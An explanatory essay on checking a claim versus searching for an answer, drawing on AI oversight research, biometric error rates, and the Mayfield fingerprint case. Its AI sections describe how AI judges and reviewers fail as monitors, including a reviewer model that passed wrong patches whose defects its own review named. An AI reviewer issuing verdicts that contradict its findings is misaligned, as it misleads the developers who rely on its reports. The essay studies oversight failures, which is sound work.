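# Checking a claim and searching for an answer as different oversight problems

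## What is the difference between checking a claim and searching for an answer?

An overseer can ask a reviewer to check a specific claim about a piece of work, or ask an open question and leave the reviewer to find the answer. For example, a manager could ask someone reviewing a 500-line program "Is line 40 a bug?" or "What is wrong with this code?" A reviewer who could answer the second question perfectly could also answer the first, but a reviewer could be right about line 40 and know nothing about the other 499 lines.

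In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike (2023) used this contrast to explain how people might supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge. He said that people are not good at finding all the bugs in a large body of code. But if a language model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than she could have found it. Leike treated this as one case of a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), evaluation is easier because only generation has to search a vast space.

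In a check, the asker supplies one candidate and one claim about it, and the checker accepts or rejects the claim. The candidate can be a person, a document, an answer, a proof or an alleged flaw. In this example, the candidate is line 40 and the claim is that it contains a bug. In a search, the asker supplies a question and a space of possibilities, and the searcher returns whatever answers the question, which may be one item, a long list or nothing.

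*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that write answer keys and test suites, defines the two problems formally. Let V be the space of candidates and S* the set of correct ones. A checker receives one candidate x from V and says whether it belongs to S*. A searcher has to produce a whole set that should equal S*, so it must decide what to include and when to stop. If V is a short list, the searcher can check every member and keep those that pass, but this is impossible when V contains all the ways a program might be wrong.

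A question's grammar does not determine whether answering it requires checking a claim or searching for an answer. "Is there any bug in this program?" is a yes-or-no question, but it does not identify a suspected bug to check, so an honest "no" requires searching the whole program.

### The same pair in other fields

Biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, has official names for the two tasks. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022) divides recognition into verification, which confirms a claim by comparison, and identification, which searches a database of enrolled people for one individual. Biometric Update's *Verification vs. Identification Systems* describes verification as checking whether a person is who they say they are, and identification as answering "Who is this person?"

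Unlocking a phone is a check. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* explains that the phone stores a mathematical template of its owner's finger or face at set-up, makes a new template at each attempt, and computes a score for how similar the two are. Naming a stranger from a fingerprint is a search, because nobody has claimed an identity for the system to check. The system returns either a ranked list of candidates or, according to IEEE's *Biometric identification*, a decision that the print belongs to no one on file.

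In face recognition, the two tasks lie on a single scale. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* (Grother, Micheals and Phillips, 2003) starts from the watch list task, in which a system compares a face with N records and should name the person if one of the records is theirs, and raise no alarm otherwise. When N is 1, this task becomes verification. This result depends on the gallery, the finite set of enrolled records, which a computer can search completely. The reviewer whose manager asks what is wrong with the code has no such set to search.

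An editor confirming a citation checks whether one paper supports one statement, while a scholar who wants all the relevant papers has to search a literature of unknown extent. AI evaluation involves both kinds of task. A grader checks an answer against a given standard, but an auditor has to discover how a model fails. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, presented tools for both from the research organisation Transluce. Transluce's investigator agents search for situations that trigger failures, and its tool Docent turns a vague description of a behaviour into a concrete rubric that a grader can use to check individual cases.

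### The errors, and who can notice them

A checker can accept a wrong candidate (a false accept) or reject a right one (a false reject). The same mistake can be either, depending on how the claim is worded. When line 40 is faulty and the reviewer lets it pass, she has made a false reject if the claim was "line 40 is a bug" and a false accept if it was "line 40 is correct".

A searcher can also make false accepts by returning wrong candidates as hits. In addition, she can leave out something she should have returned (a miss), rank the most important item too low, or stop while there is more to find. Stopping too soon is one cause of misses, and the only one that searching longer fixes.

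| Error | Where it arises | In the code review | Who could notice, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accept | Check and search | The reviewer calls a sound line a bug | The programmer who sets out to repair the line, soon after the review |
| False reject | Check | The reviewer says line 40 is fine, and it is faulty | Whoever raised the claim, on reading the verdict; failing that, users when the program breaks |
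| Miss | Search | A faulty line does not appear in the report | Nobody, from the report alone; later, someone who meets the failure or searches again |
| Wrong ranking | Search | The most serious bug stands ninth in the list | A reader who gets as far as the ninth item |
| Stopping too soon | Search | The reviewer hands in her report with half the code unread | The reviewer at the time, if she kept track; others only from a record of what she covered, or by searching further |

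A false reject comes to light sooner when the person it harms is present. As Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute, remarked in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, a phone's owner knows at once when it wrongly refuses her, and a second attempt usually solves the problem. A false accept on the same phone is harder to notice because the only witness is the intruder, who has no reason to report it. Grother pointed out that a false accept in a search of police records puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. A careful investigator may clear that person, but by then the error has already done some harm.

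A checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer even though its own report contains evidence of the error. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on single patches (proposed repairs to a program), some of which were plausible but wrong. Claude Haiku, one of the models tested, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, but it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A developer could have caught those 16 patches the same day, before merging them, by reading the full reviews instead of only the verdicts.

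Omissions are harder to catch than wrong inclusions, because a reviewer can see and dispute an item that is on the page but has to think of a missing one herself. When Chen and colleagues planted both kinds of error in answer keys, language models detected the wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as the omissions. *GBQA* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents hunt for bugs in games, ranks agents mainly by how many known bugs they find, on the grounds that human reviewers can filter out false reports, while undetected defects may remain in the released product.

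The order of findings matters because readers may stop before the end of the list. For that reason, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports two scores for its AI reviewers: how often a known security flaw appears anywhere among the findings, and how often it comes first. The second score represents a developer who reads only the top finding and so would miss a flaw ranked second.

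AI agents can stop searching very early. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to audit whole software repositories. The agents reported a handful of findings each and recovered under 1% of the bugs that the maintainers went on to fix. When the researchers split each repository into small sets of files and gave each set its own session, that share rose roughly tenfold. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) suggests that it is hard to tell from the results when to stop searching. The study pooled the findings of repeated independent readings of the same code to see whether the total would level off. Later readings added less and less, but the curve failed the test for flatness that the researchers had set beforehand, so they reported diminishing returns without claiming to have found a limit.

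### Threshold, base rate, precision and recall

Four quantities describe how well a check or a search performs, and all four can be defined from the same few counts. Suppose that 20 of the program's 500 lines contain a bug. An AI reviewer gives every line a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 70 or more. The results are as follows.

| | Line has a bug | Line is sound | Total |
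|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 456 | 460 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

The threshold is the score at which acceptance begins, here 70. The base rate is the share of candidates that are right before anyone checks them. Each line is a candidate bug, so the base rate is 20/500, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged lines that have a bug, which is 16/40, or 40%. Recall is the share of buggy lines that the reviewer flagged, which is 16/20, or 80%. The two fractions have the same numerator and differ only in the denominator. A University of Cambridge lecture on document retrieval writes them as conditional probabilities, precision as P(relevant | retrieved) and recall as P(retrieved | relevant).

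If the threshold rises to 90, the reviewer might flag 15 lines, of which 12 have a bug. Precision doubles to 12/15, or 80%, while recall falls to 12/20, or 60%. The programmer has 3 false alarms to deal with instead of 24, but the reviewer misses 8 bugs instead of 4. Every threshold trades false alarms against misses, and the right one depends on how much harm each error does. For a phone, NIST suggests that a good setting might let a random stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and refuse the owner once in 100,000. The same false accept rate at a busy airport or prison could cause many disruptions a day, so the operator there would need a different threshold. ISO/IEC (2022) notes that a confirmed claim is one that has met a threshold, which does not make it true.

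The base rate has a less obvious effect. Put the threshold back at 70, where the reviewer accepts 80% of real bugs (16 of 20) and 5% of sound lines (24 of 480). This time colleagues send in 40 alleged bugs, half of them real. With the same error rates the reviewer accepts 16 of the 20 real bugs and 1 of the 20 false ones, and precision is 16/17, or 94%. The reviewer is no better than before, but the candidates are. Chen and colleagues give the general formula, in which b is the base rate, TPR the share of right candidates that the checker accepts and FPR the share of wrong ones:

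precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

With b at 0.04 the formula gives 0.40, and with b at 0.5 it gives 0.94. A checker's high score on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how often its acceptances will be correct in a search. Right answers are usually rare in a search, and every further record is another chance of a false match, as IEEE observes of biometrics.

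Recall was easy to calculate in this example only because the number of bugs was fixed at 20. In a real program, nobody knows that number. As a substitute, Paina and colleagues took 20 repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected the 2,457 existing bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best AI configuration found 20.8% of these bugs, and no model had more than 8.1% of its findings match a maintainer's fix. That match rate understates precision, because a panel of AI judges, which agreed well with a human grader, confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings as real bugs. Most of what the agents reported would therefore pass an item-by-item check, even though the same reports missed about four fifths of the bugs on the maintainers' list.

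### What overseeing an AI system means

Overseeing an AI system means assessing what it produces and using those assessments to steer its training and use. In an interview with Leike for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin summed up the usual training method, in which people rate a model's outputs and the ratings push the model in the desired direction. Language models now do some of the rating themselves, and a model in that role is called an AI judge. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) discusses such models both as reward models, whose scores steer training, and as monitors that watch a system's traffic after release. Developers also have AI judges pick the best of several attempts or filter out bad ones, as *Tampered ML* (2026) points out. At OpenAI, a code review model already read every internal pull request, meaning every change to the company's code proposed by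 a programmer or a model, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025).

Leike worried in 2023 that AI systems would take on harder and harder tasks while people's ability to evaluate the results stayed the same. If so, the wording of overseers' questions matters a good deal. In his 2024 talk, he treats oversight as a series of yes-or-no judgements without an answer key. His examples include "is the statement true?" and whether a human came to harm during an agent's long run of actions. For the first question, the judge has a specific claim to check. The question about harm also has a yes-or-no answer, but the judge has to search the whole record unless someone first points to the step where the harm may have occurred.

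Overseers have reason to prefer checks where they can get them, because a check requires less of the overseer and any error concerns a specific claim that someone can re-examine. But somebody has to decide which claims to put forward. Leike conceded this difficulty in his own example, where a person can verify the bug that an assistant finds, but the assistant may have missed others.

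## Why does a search raise more false alarms than a single check?

Each record in a search is another chance of a false match, so software that almost never errs in a single check can raise a false alarm in most of its searches. In *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, John Daugman, a University of Cambridge computer scientist known for his work on iris recognition, worked out how quickly this risk grows with the number of records.

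### Daugman's formula

Suppose that a stranger with no record in the gallery presents herself to a biometric system, so that any match it returns is an error. Let P1 be the probability that the system falsely accepts her in one comparison, and N the number of records. The system correctly rejects one record with probability 1 − P1. If the comparisons are independent, it rejects all N records with probability (1 − P1)^N, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. In every other case it makes at least one false accept, so the probability of a false alarm somewhere in the search is

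PN = 1 − (1 − P1)^N

Daugman's example is a system that correctly rejects 99.9% of strangers in single checks, so P1 is 0.001. He applied the formula to galleries of 200, 2,000 and 10,000 people. The table also includes two smaller sizes for comparison.

| Records searched (N) | N × P1 | Probability of at least one false accept (PN) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.996% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
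| 2,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The system correctly rejects a stranger in about 99.9% of single checks, but when it searches about 7,000 records for a stranger, it has about a 99.9% chance of raising a false alarm.

The middle column, N × P1, is almost equal to PN when N × P1 is much smaller than 1, because two false accepts in the same search are then too rare to matter. The gap grows with the number of records, from 1% against 0.996% with 10 records to 20% against 18% with 200. With 2,000 records N × P1 is 2, which cannot be a probability. It is still the average number of false accepts per search, as it is for a gallery of any size.

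Daugman concluded from the shortcut that a system searching N records must be roughly N times better than one making single checks to be as unlikely to make a false accept. With a gallery of 10,000, keeping false alarms to one search in 1,000 would require a P1 of one in 10 million. He wrote that "merely good" verifiers are of no use as identifiers, even for databases of moderate size.

### When the assumptions fail

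Daugman assumed that the person has no record in the gallery. If she does have one, the formula hardly changes, since the other N − 1 records can still match her falsely. The system may also return the right record.

The assumption that comparisons are independent is a bigger problem, because one bad photograph can affect every comparison in a search. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, shows that a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger's. Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2022), in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, describe an earlier theory of large galleries that assumed independent scores. The theory fitted real data poorly, probably because image quality made the scores correlated.

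This kind of dependence can make the formula overestimate how many searches raise a false alarm. If false accepts cluster, one search may return five wrong records and the next four may return none. The average is still one per search, but only one search in five has raised a false alarm, and the reviewer of that search has more work to do.

A single value of P1 can also be badly wrong for a particular person, because people who resemble each other are not spread evenly through the population. Grother's slides give false match rates for one algorithm, tested at a single threshold on men aged 20 to 35. Its nominal rate was 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. Two different men born in Poland matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. A man born in Poland and a man born in Ghana matched no more than about once in a million.

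These differences matter greatly in a search. If an operator searches a gallery of 1,000 men from one country for another man from that country who is not in it, Daugman's formula gives a 3% chance of a false alarm at the nominal rate, 4% if the men are Polish and 48% if they are Ghanaian. An operator who relied on the nominal rate would therefore underestimate the chance for Ghanaian men by a factor of 16. Grother found a similar gap in actual searches. In one of his examples, the threshold was set to give a false alarm in one search in 500, but the rate for East Asian women reached 1 in 16.

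Relatives are harder still to tell apart. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, put photographs of one twin from each pair into a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and searched for the other twin. The search very often matched the wrong twin, even at a threshold where only one ordinary search in 1,000 would produce a false match, although the algorithm did reject most twins of different sexes. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up about 3.2% of US births in 2022, so a large gallery is bound to contain many people whose twin is not in it. A phone can confuse relatives too, but its owner has at most a few siblings who might try to unlock it, whereas a national database contains hundreds of thousands of other people's siblings.

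Some apparent false alarms come from errors in the labels rather than in the software. If a clerk has entered the same person under two names, a search may return the second record, and an evaluator who trusts the labels will count that correct match as a false alarm.

### How evaluators score a search

NIST tests search software with two sets of people. Those in the first set have a record in the gallery, which evaluators call the person's mate, and those in the second set have none. Grother and his co-authors define an error rate for each:

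- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches without a mate that return at least one record at or above the threshold. It is the measured counterpart of Daugman's PN.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches with a mate in which the mate scores below the threshold, or ranks too low for anyone to look at it.

Operators often choose a threshold based on how many alarms their staff can handle. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and searches each photograph for an existing record under another name. If the staff can review 10 cases an hour around the clock, or 240 a day, the office might set the threshold to give an FPIR of 0.024.

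Some searches look like checks to the person at the camera. A passenger who boards a cruise ship by showing her face claims only to be one of the passengers. She gives no name, so the system must compare her with everyone on the passenger list. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) point out in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that this is harder to secure than a check of one named person, for the reason Daugman gave.

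Police investigators usually search without a similarity threshold. If an investigator asks for the 50 records most like a photograph from a crime scene, the software returns 50 records however poor the resemblance, even when the person in the photograph isn't in the database. By NIST's definition, the software's false positive rate without a threshold is therefore 100%, and only the human reviewer can reject the wrong candidates. Reviewers make mistakes, and some wrongful arrests have begun with such a search.

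An algorithm can have a low miss rate on a ranked list and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. In NIST's 2018 evaluation, a Microsoft algorithm searched a gallery of 12 million people. When the person it was looking for was in the gallery, it failed to rank them first in only 0.45% of searches. When NIST set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery would raise a false alarm, the same algorithm missed 15.8% of the people who were in it. Most of those people were still at the top of the list, but their scores were too low to distinguish them from a stranger who happened to come first.

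### How well current systems search

Search software has improved a great deal since then. The table gives miss rates that NIST published in 2026. The iris figures come from its results page for one algorithm, updated in May, and the fingerprint figures come from its *FRIFTE E1N Report Card* (June 2026) on an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC.

| Sample | Gallery | Misses at FPIR 1 in 100 | Misses at FPIR 1 in 1,000 | Mate not ranked first |
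|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both irises | 500,000 people | 0.51% | 0.61% | 0.37% |
| One iris | 1 million irises | 1.2% | 11.3% | 0.83% |
| Two index fingers | 1.6 million people | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Four fingers of the left hand | 3 million people | 0.16% | 0.30% | 0.09% |
| Ten fingers, pressed flat | 5 million people | 0.01% | 0.19% | 0.28% |

In the one-iris row, cutting false alarms from one search in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the misses by nine. With both irises, the same change adds almost no misses, because a stranger who resembles someone in one eye seldom resembles them in the other.

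The last figure in the bottom row is the largest, which looks odd. NIST's thresholded fingerprint figures count a mate as found anywhere on the list of 100 if its score is high enough, so a search can count as successful even when somebody else is in first place.

Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that a face recognition algorithm NEC submitted in January 2025 had an error rate of 0.07% with a gallery of 12 million mugshots. NIST's face search test compares miss rates at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 3 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. In his 2026 talk, Grother also described an informal trial in which he added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. The portrait came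 up in first place with a high score when he searched with several difficult photographs, including a full profile taken in 2014. With another photograph, it ranked outside the top 50.

These results are for good systems, and mostly for samples collected under supervision. They show that a search of millions of records can avoid overwhelming its operator with false alarms, but only if the software meets Daugman's severe requirement. In the 2021 face evaluation, the two best algorithms could hold false alarms to about one search in 400 before their misses began to rise steeply. Grother and colleagues calculated the equivalent rate for a single comparison. About 331,000 searches of 12 million records make almost 4 trillion comparisons, and 828 of them produced false positives, or about one in 5 billion.

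### How likely is a hit to be right?

The FPIR describes searches for people who are not in the gallery, but someone looking at a hit wants to know whether the record belongs to the person in the photograph. How likely that is also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of searches that are for people in the gallery.

Suppose a system searches a gallery of a million face records with a false accept rate of one in a million. NIST's one-to-one face test uses that rate by default, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, and Apple claims about the same rate for unlocking a phone with Face ID. Suppose also that half the people searched for have a record, and that the system wrongly rejects 5% of true matches.

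The average search then produces 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 right hits. It also makes about a million comparisons with the wrong records, which produce about one wrong hit at a rate of one false accept per million. Over 1,000 searches, that makes 475 right hits and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 32% of the hits are right.

The precision formula from the previous section gives the same result if each comparison counts as a candidate. Half the searches contain one true pair among a million comparisons, so the base rate is one in two million. The false accept rate is one in a million, so false accepts outnumber true pairs by two to one even if the system accepts every true pair.

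The wrong hits do not arrive one per search. By Daugman's formula 63% of searches contain at least one, and the rest have none. An investigator might hope that a search with a single hit would be more trustworthy, and it is, but that hit is still right only 47.5% of the time. (With an average of one wrong hit, a search is as likely to return no wrong records as exactly one, so a lone hit is right as often as the system finds a true match, which is 0.5 × 0.95.)

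If the same software, at the same threshold, checked passports at a gate where 99% of travellers are who they claim to be, it would accept 940,500 of the 990,000 honest travellers in every million. It would compare each of the 10,000 impostors with only one record, so at one false accept per million comparisons it should let through an average of 0.01 impostors, or about one for every 94 million correct acceptances.

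The search and the gate differ in the number of comparisons and the honesty of the people, but the number of comparisons matters far more here. Even if half the travellers at the gate were impostors, there would still be 950,000 correct acceptances for each wrong one. This calculation assumes that impostors are random strangers. An impostor who borrows a lookalike's passport or can keep trying has a better chance of getting through.

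A stricter threshold can make the search trustworthy, if the software can still recognize true matches at that threshold. For 99% of hits to be right in the million-record example, the false accept rate would have to fall to about one in 200 million. At the one in 5 billion that the best face algorithms reached in 2021, more than 99.9% would be right, assuming the false reject rate stayed at 5%. If an operator keeps the threshold used for a phone or a passport gate, only 32% of hits will be right.

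### What changes as the gallery grows

In the simplest kind of search, the software compares a person with each of N records separately and sorts the scores. Adding records does not change how she scores against her own record. At a fixed threshold, the system therefore finds her as often as before, but false alarms rise almost in proportion to N until they become common. If the operator raises the threshold to hold false alarms steady as records are added, the system misses more true matches instead.

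Some software searches an index or a tree, or adjusts each score according to the other records in the gallery. Grother and colleagues note that such adjustments can keep the FPIR nearly independent of N, so the operator doesn't need to reset the threshold. Daugman's formula no longer applies directly in that case. A possible drawback of the adjustment is that the score for a true match may depend on who else is in the gallery.

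Increasing the size of a database affects some measures of accuracy but not others. Friedman and colleagues created artificial biometric data for up to 100,000 people and repeated their tests on mugshots of about 13,000 real people. They measured the rank-one identification rate, which is how often the right record comes first. For single comparisons, they also drew the ROC curve, which shows the trade-off between false accepts and false rejects as the threshold changes.

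Neither the ROC curve nor the equal error rate, the point on the curve where false accepts and false rejects are equally common, changed systematically with the size of the gallery. This is expected, because both describe an average comparison between two samples, and adding people only adds more comparisons of the same kind. The rank-one rate fell linearly with the logarithm of gallery size, so each doubling of the gallery lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. A person's own record ranks first only if it scores higher than every wrong one, and the highest of 64,000 wrong scores is usually higher than the highest of 1,000.

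A developer who reports only an equal error rate can get the same figure on 1,000 people and on 100,000, and not notice that identification has become worse.

The two measures are nonetheless connected. Phillips (1999), in *On Performance Statistics for Biometric Systems*, proved that the ROC curve is a lower bound for the cumulative match curve, which plots how often the right record ranks first, in the top two, and so on. He showed that the bound is tight, meaning no higher bound holds in every case, and used it to describe what happens as a gallery grows. He checked the results against a 1996 test of a simple face recognition algorithm.

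To rank first among 1,000 records, a person's own record must outscore all the others, so the false accept rate at its score must be below about one in 1,000. Among a million records, the rate must be below about one in a million. A larger gallery therefore moves the rank-one rate, roughly, to a stricter point on the same ROC curve, where the system rejects more true matches, so identification can get worse even if the curve doesn't change.

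The size of the loss depends on how flat the curve is at that end. In NIST's 2021 face tests, enlarging the gallery to 12 million people raised miss rates considerably less than letting up to 18 years pass between the two photographs. Friedman and colleagues found that giving the system more independent features to compare can fully restore the rank-one rate, and that the number of features needed to hold it steady grows only with the logarithm of the gallery size. Going from 1,000 people to a million would therefore take about twice as many additional features as going from 1,000 to about 32,000.

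## What does a check prove when a search chose the candidate?

Many checks are made on a candidate found by a search. A computer returns a list of candidates, someone picks the most promising one, and an expert compares two fingerprints or photographs and says whether they come from the same person. The expert has one claim about one candidate to judge, as in any other check, but this candidate was selected because his fingerprint or face resembles the wanted person's more closely than millions of others do. In 2004, such a resemblance helped to put an innocent American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, in jail for two weeks.

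### The Mayfield case

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. An examiner named Green marked seven details in the print and searched the Bureau's database, which held more than 470 million prints from 47 million people. The search returned 20 candidates. On March 19, Green identified the print as belonging to Brandon Mayfield, whose prints were on file because of his military service and an arrest as a teenager.

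The FBI Laboratory required a second examiner to verify every identification. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified this one, and the head of the unit, Wieners, reviewed the result and agreed. On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. According to *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2006 report by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the Laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed.

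The FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, someone whose testimony the authorities want to secure. The court then appointed Kenneth Moses, an outside expert whom Mayfield's own lawyers had chosen, and he also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. Mayfield went free and the FBI withdrew its identification only after the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

### Why the resemblance proved so little

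Mayfield's fingerprint did look like Daoud's. The DOJ report *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* describes up to ten details, such as points where a ridge ends or splits in two, that had roughly the same position and direction in both men's prints, with the same number of ridges between them. In earlier reports of different fingers that looked alike, the prints shared at most eight or nine such details. Moses said he shifted towards the FBI's view after counting eight, because he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing so many.

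Ten shared details would have been strong evidence against a man the police already suspected for other reasons. Suppose prints from different fingers match this closely by chance once in every 100 million comparisons. If an examiner compares the print with a suspect's ten fingers, the risk of a misleading match is one in 10 million. A search of 470 million prints would find 4.7 misleading matches on average, and by Daugman's formula it would find at least one about 99% of the time. The examiner might have the same two prints on the desk in both cases, but when a search supplied the candidate, the risk of a misleading match is that of the whole search.

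The Inspector General observed that the database had worked as intended. It is designed to find the prints most like the one submitted, so when it doesn't find the source, it returns the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. Rules of thumb about how many matching details are enough offer little protection against this. Experts were proposing a standard of 12 in 1914, long before a computer could search millions of prints for the closest coincidental match.

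Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner, spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications. He told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 of them, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. This is suggestive, but it does not give an error rate, because Smith did not say how many correct identifications came from searches over the same period.

### Reasoning backwards from the candidate

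The ten shared details do not explain the whole mistake, because Green reported 15. A crime-scene print is often smudged and incomplete, and an apparent ridge ending may be a gap where the finger left no mark. An examiner who has already seen a clear ridge ending in a known print may start to see one in the smudge. For this reason, examiners are supposed to study the crime-scene print before they look at anyone's known prints. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues* quotes FBI unit chief Stephen Meagher, who said that this order limits the bias that a known print can introduce.

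Green's database search left a record of how he had read the print before he saw Mayfield's. Afterwards he changed his reading of five of the seven details. He reclassified three splits as ridge endings and one ridge ending as a split, and he moved another detail down by one ridge. All five changes made the print look more like Mayfield's. A later comparison with Daoud's finger showed that Green's first reading had been right for four of the five.

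Green also charted five details that Daoud's finger does not have and for which the Inspector General found little or no support in the crime-scene print. These raised the total from 10 to 15. The Laboratory required a supervisor's written approval for any identification based on fewer than 12 details, so adding the five also removed the need for that approval. This probably made no difference, since the supervisor would have been Wieners, who agreed with Green.

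The examiners treated tiny features, such as pores and specks between the ridges, just as selectively. They counted those that fitted Mayfield as similarities and attributed the rest to distortion. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots appeared in only one of Mayfield's known prints and were missing from another impression of the same finger made on the same day. None of these features matched Daoud's prints.

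The examiners also had an explanation for each larger difference. They decided that the part of the print that did not fit Mayfield at all came from a second touch. They attributed differences in the distances between details to the finger slipping or twisting, although some distances were longer than in Mayfield's print and others, in the same direction, were shorter. The Inspector General found each explanation plausible but thought that the identification depended on too many of them.

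Some examiners defend going back and forth between the two prints, and a clear print can help an expert interpret a blurred one. But the features that the clear print helped the expert see are not independent evidence of a match. Unless the examiner recorded the blurred print's features before looking at the clear one, nobody, including the examiner, can tell which features those were.

### Independent and inherited confirmation

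Four experienced examiners agreed that the print was Mayfield's. If each had an independent one in 100 chance of making such a mistake, all four would be wrong only once in 100 million cases. But confirmation is independent only if the second checker has a fair chance of being right when the first is wrong. If the second verdict depends on the first, or on whatever misled the first checker, the confirmation is inherited.

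Wieners agreed at least partly because Green and Massey had. He admitted that his high regard for them had biased his review, and he did not carry out a full examination of his own. It is less clear whether Massey reached his conclusion independently, because he declined to be interviewed and left no notes of his reasoning. After the error, the FBI convened an international panel of seven examiners, members of which thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted both men's reviews. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to say this of Massey, who had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints and whose colleagues described him as hard to influence.

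The Inspector General also pointed out that Moses made the same mistake with no FBI colleague to please, which is a reasonable argument against blaming office politics. But Moses also knew the FBI's verdict, and he relied on most of the same ten details. His agreement therefore does not show whether the verdict or the resemblance misled him, and it added much less to the case against Mayfield than an outside expert's opinion normally would.

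Examiners who know an earlier verdict can still disagree with it, as the Spanish examiners did when they rejected the match for which Green had prepared them charts. But such disagreement was very rare inside the FBI. Wieners said he had not had to settle any disputes between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. That record could result from careful examiners hardly ever making mistakes or from verifiers hardly ever objecting.

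### Recorded features, blind verification and decoys

The DOJ report *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* contains 18 recommendations, several of which directly address these problems. One is that examiners should record the features they see in a crime-scene print before comparing it closely with a known print. They should give less weight to anything they notice only afterwards.

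Most database searches do not lead to an identification, so making a full record every time would waste a lot of work. As a compromise, the Inspector General suggested that an examiner could glance through the candidates first. If one looked promising, she would set that candidate aside and finish her notes on the crime-scene print before going on. This saves time but gives up some of the protection, since she has already seen the candidate when she writes the notes.

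In blind verification, the second examiner receives the prints without knowing what the first one concluded, so the first conclusion can't influence the second. The FBI's review teams proposed one blind verification for each laboratory report, with decoy prints mixed in with the real ones. In up to 10% of these verifications, the prints would be hard to tell apart and no earlier examiner would have declared a match.

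The Inspector General thought that verifiers would be able to recognise the blind test and might relax for the rest of the case. The office preferred to include non-matching decoys in a small percentage of all verifications, and to have someone other than the first examiner choose them. Because the laboratory knows the right answer to each decoy, it can also count how often its verifiers approve a false match, which it cannot learn from thousands of unanimous verifications. The decoys have to be difficult, however, and one consultant worried that close non-matches were too rare to supply them.

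A blind verifier still sees the candidate that the search picked. If two prints look enough alike to deceive one careful examiner, they may deceive another who knows nothing of the first one's work. The Inspector General therefore suggested a second independent verification whenever the only print linking a suspect to a case was identified through a database search, as it was with Mayfield. The office also objected to treating a verifier's refusal to confirm a match as a conflict for a supervisor to resolve, because the verifier might be talked into agreeing. It suggested that new examiners redo the comparison from the beginning instead.

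The Laboratory did try blind re-examination on 16 of its roughly 1,200 identifications from database searches. All 16 came from searches of digital images, and each went to an examiner who did not know the original conclusion. The re-examinations confirmed all 16. This is mildly reassuring, but if one search-based identification in 20 were wrong, a sample of 16 would contain no errors 44% of the time.

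In a 2011 follow-up review, the Inspector General's office found that the Laboratory had required examiners to complete and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at known prints, and had adopted blind verification for some identifications.

### Face recognition arrests

Police can make the same mistake with faces, and the person who confirms the match may be an eyewitness. In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, over 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, an employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run grainy surveillance photos through a face recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photo out of a lineup, and the police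 used the match and the worker's statement to obtain a warrant.

The program had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the surveillance photos, so anyone trying to pick that man out of the lineup was more likely to choose Dillon, guilty or not. The lineup was therefore less independent as confirmation than it may have looked. The ACLU (2024) had already argued, in a brief about a Detroit arrest, that an eyewitness identification based solely on a face search result is inherently suggestive.

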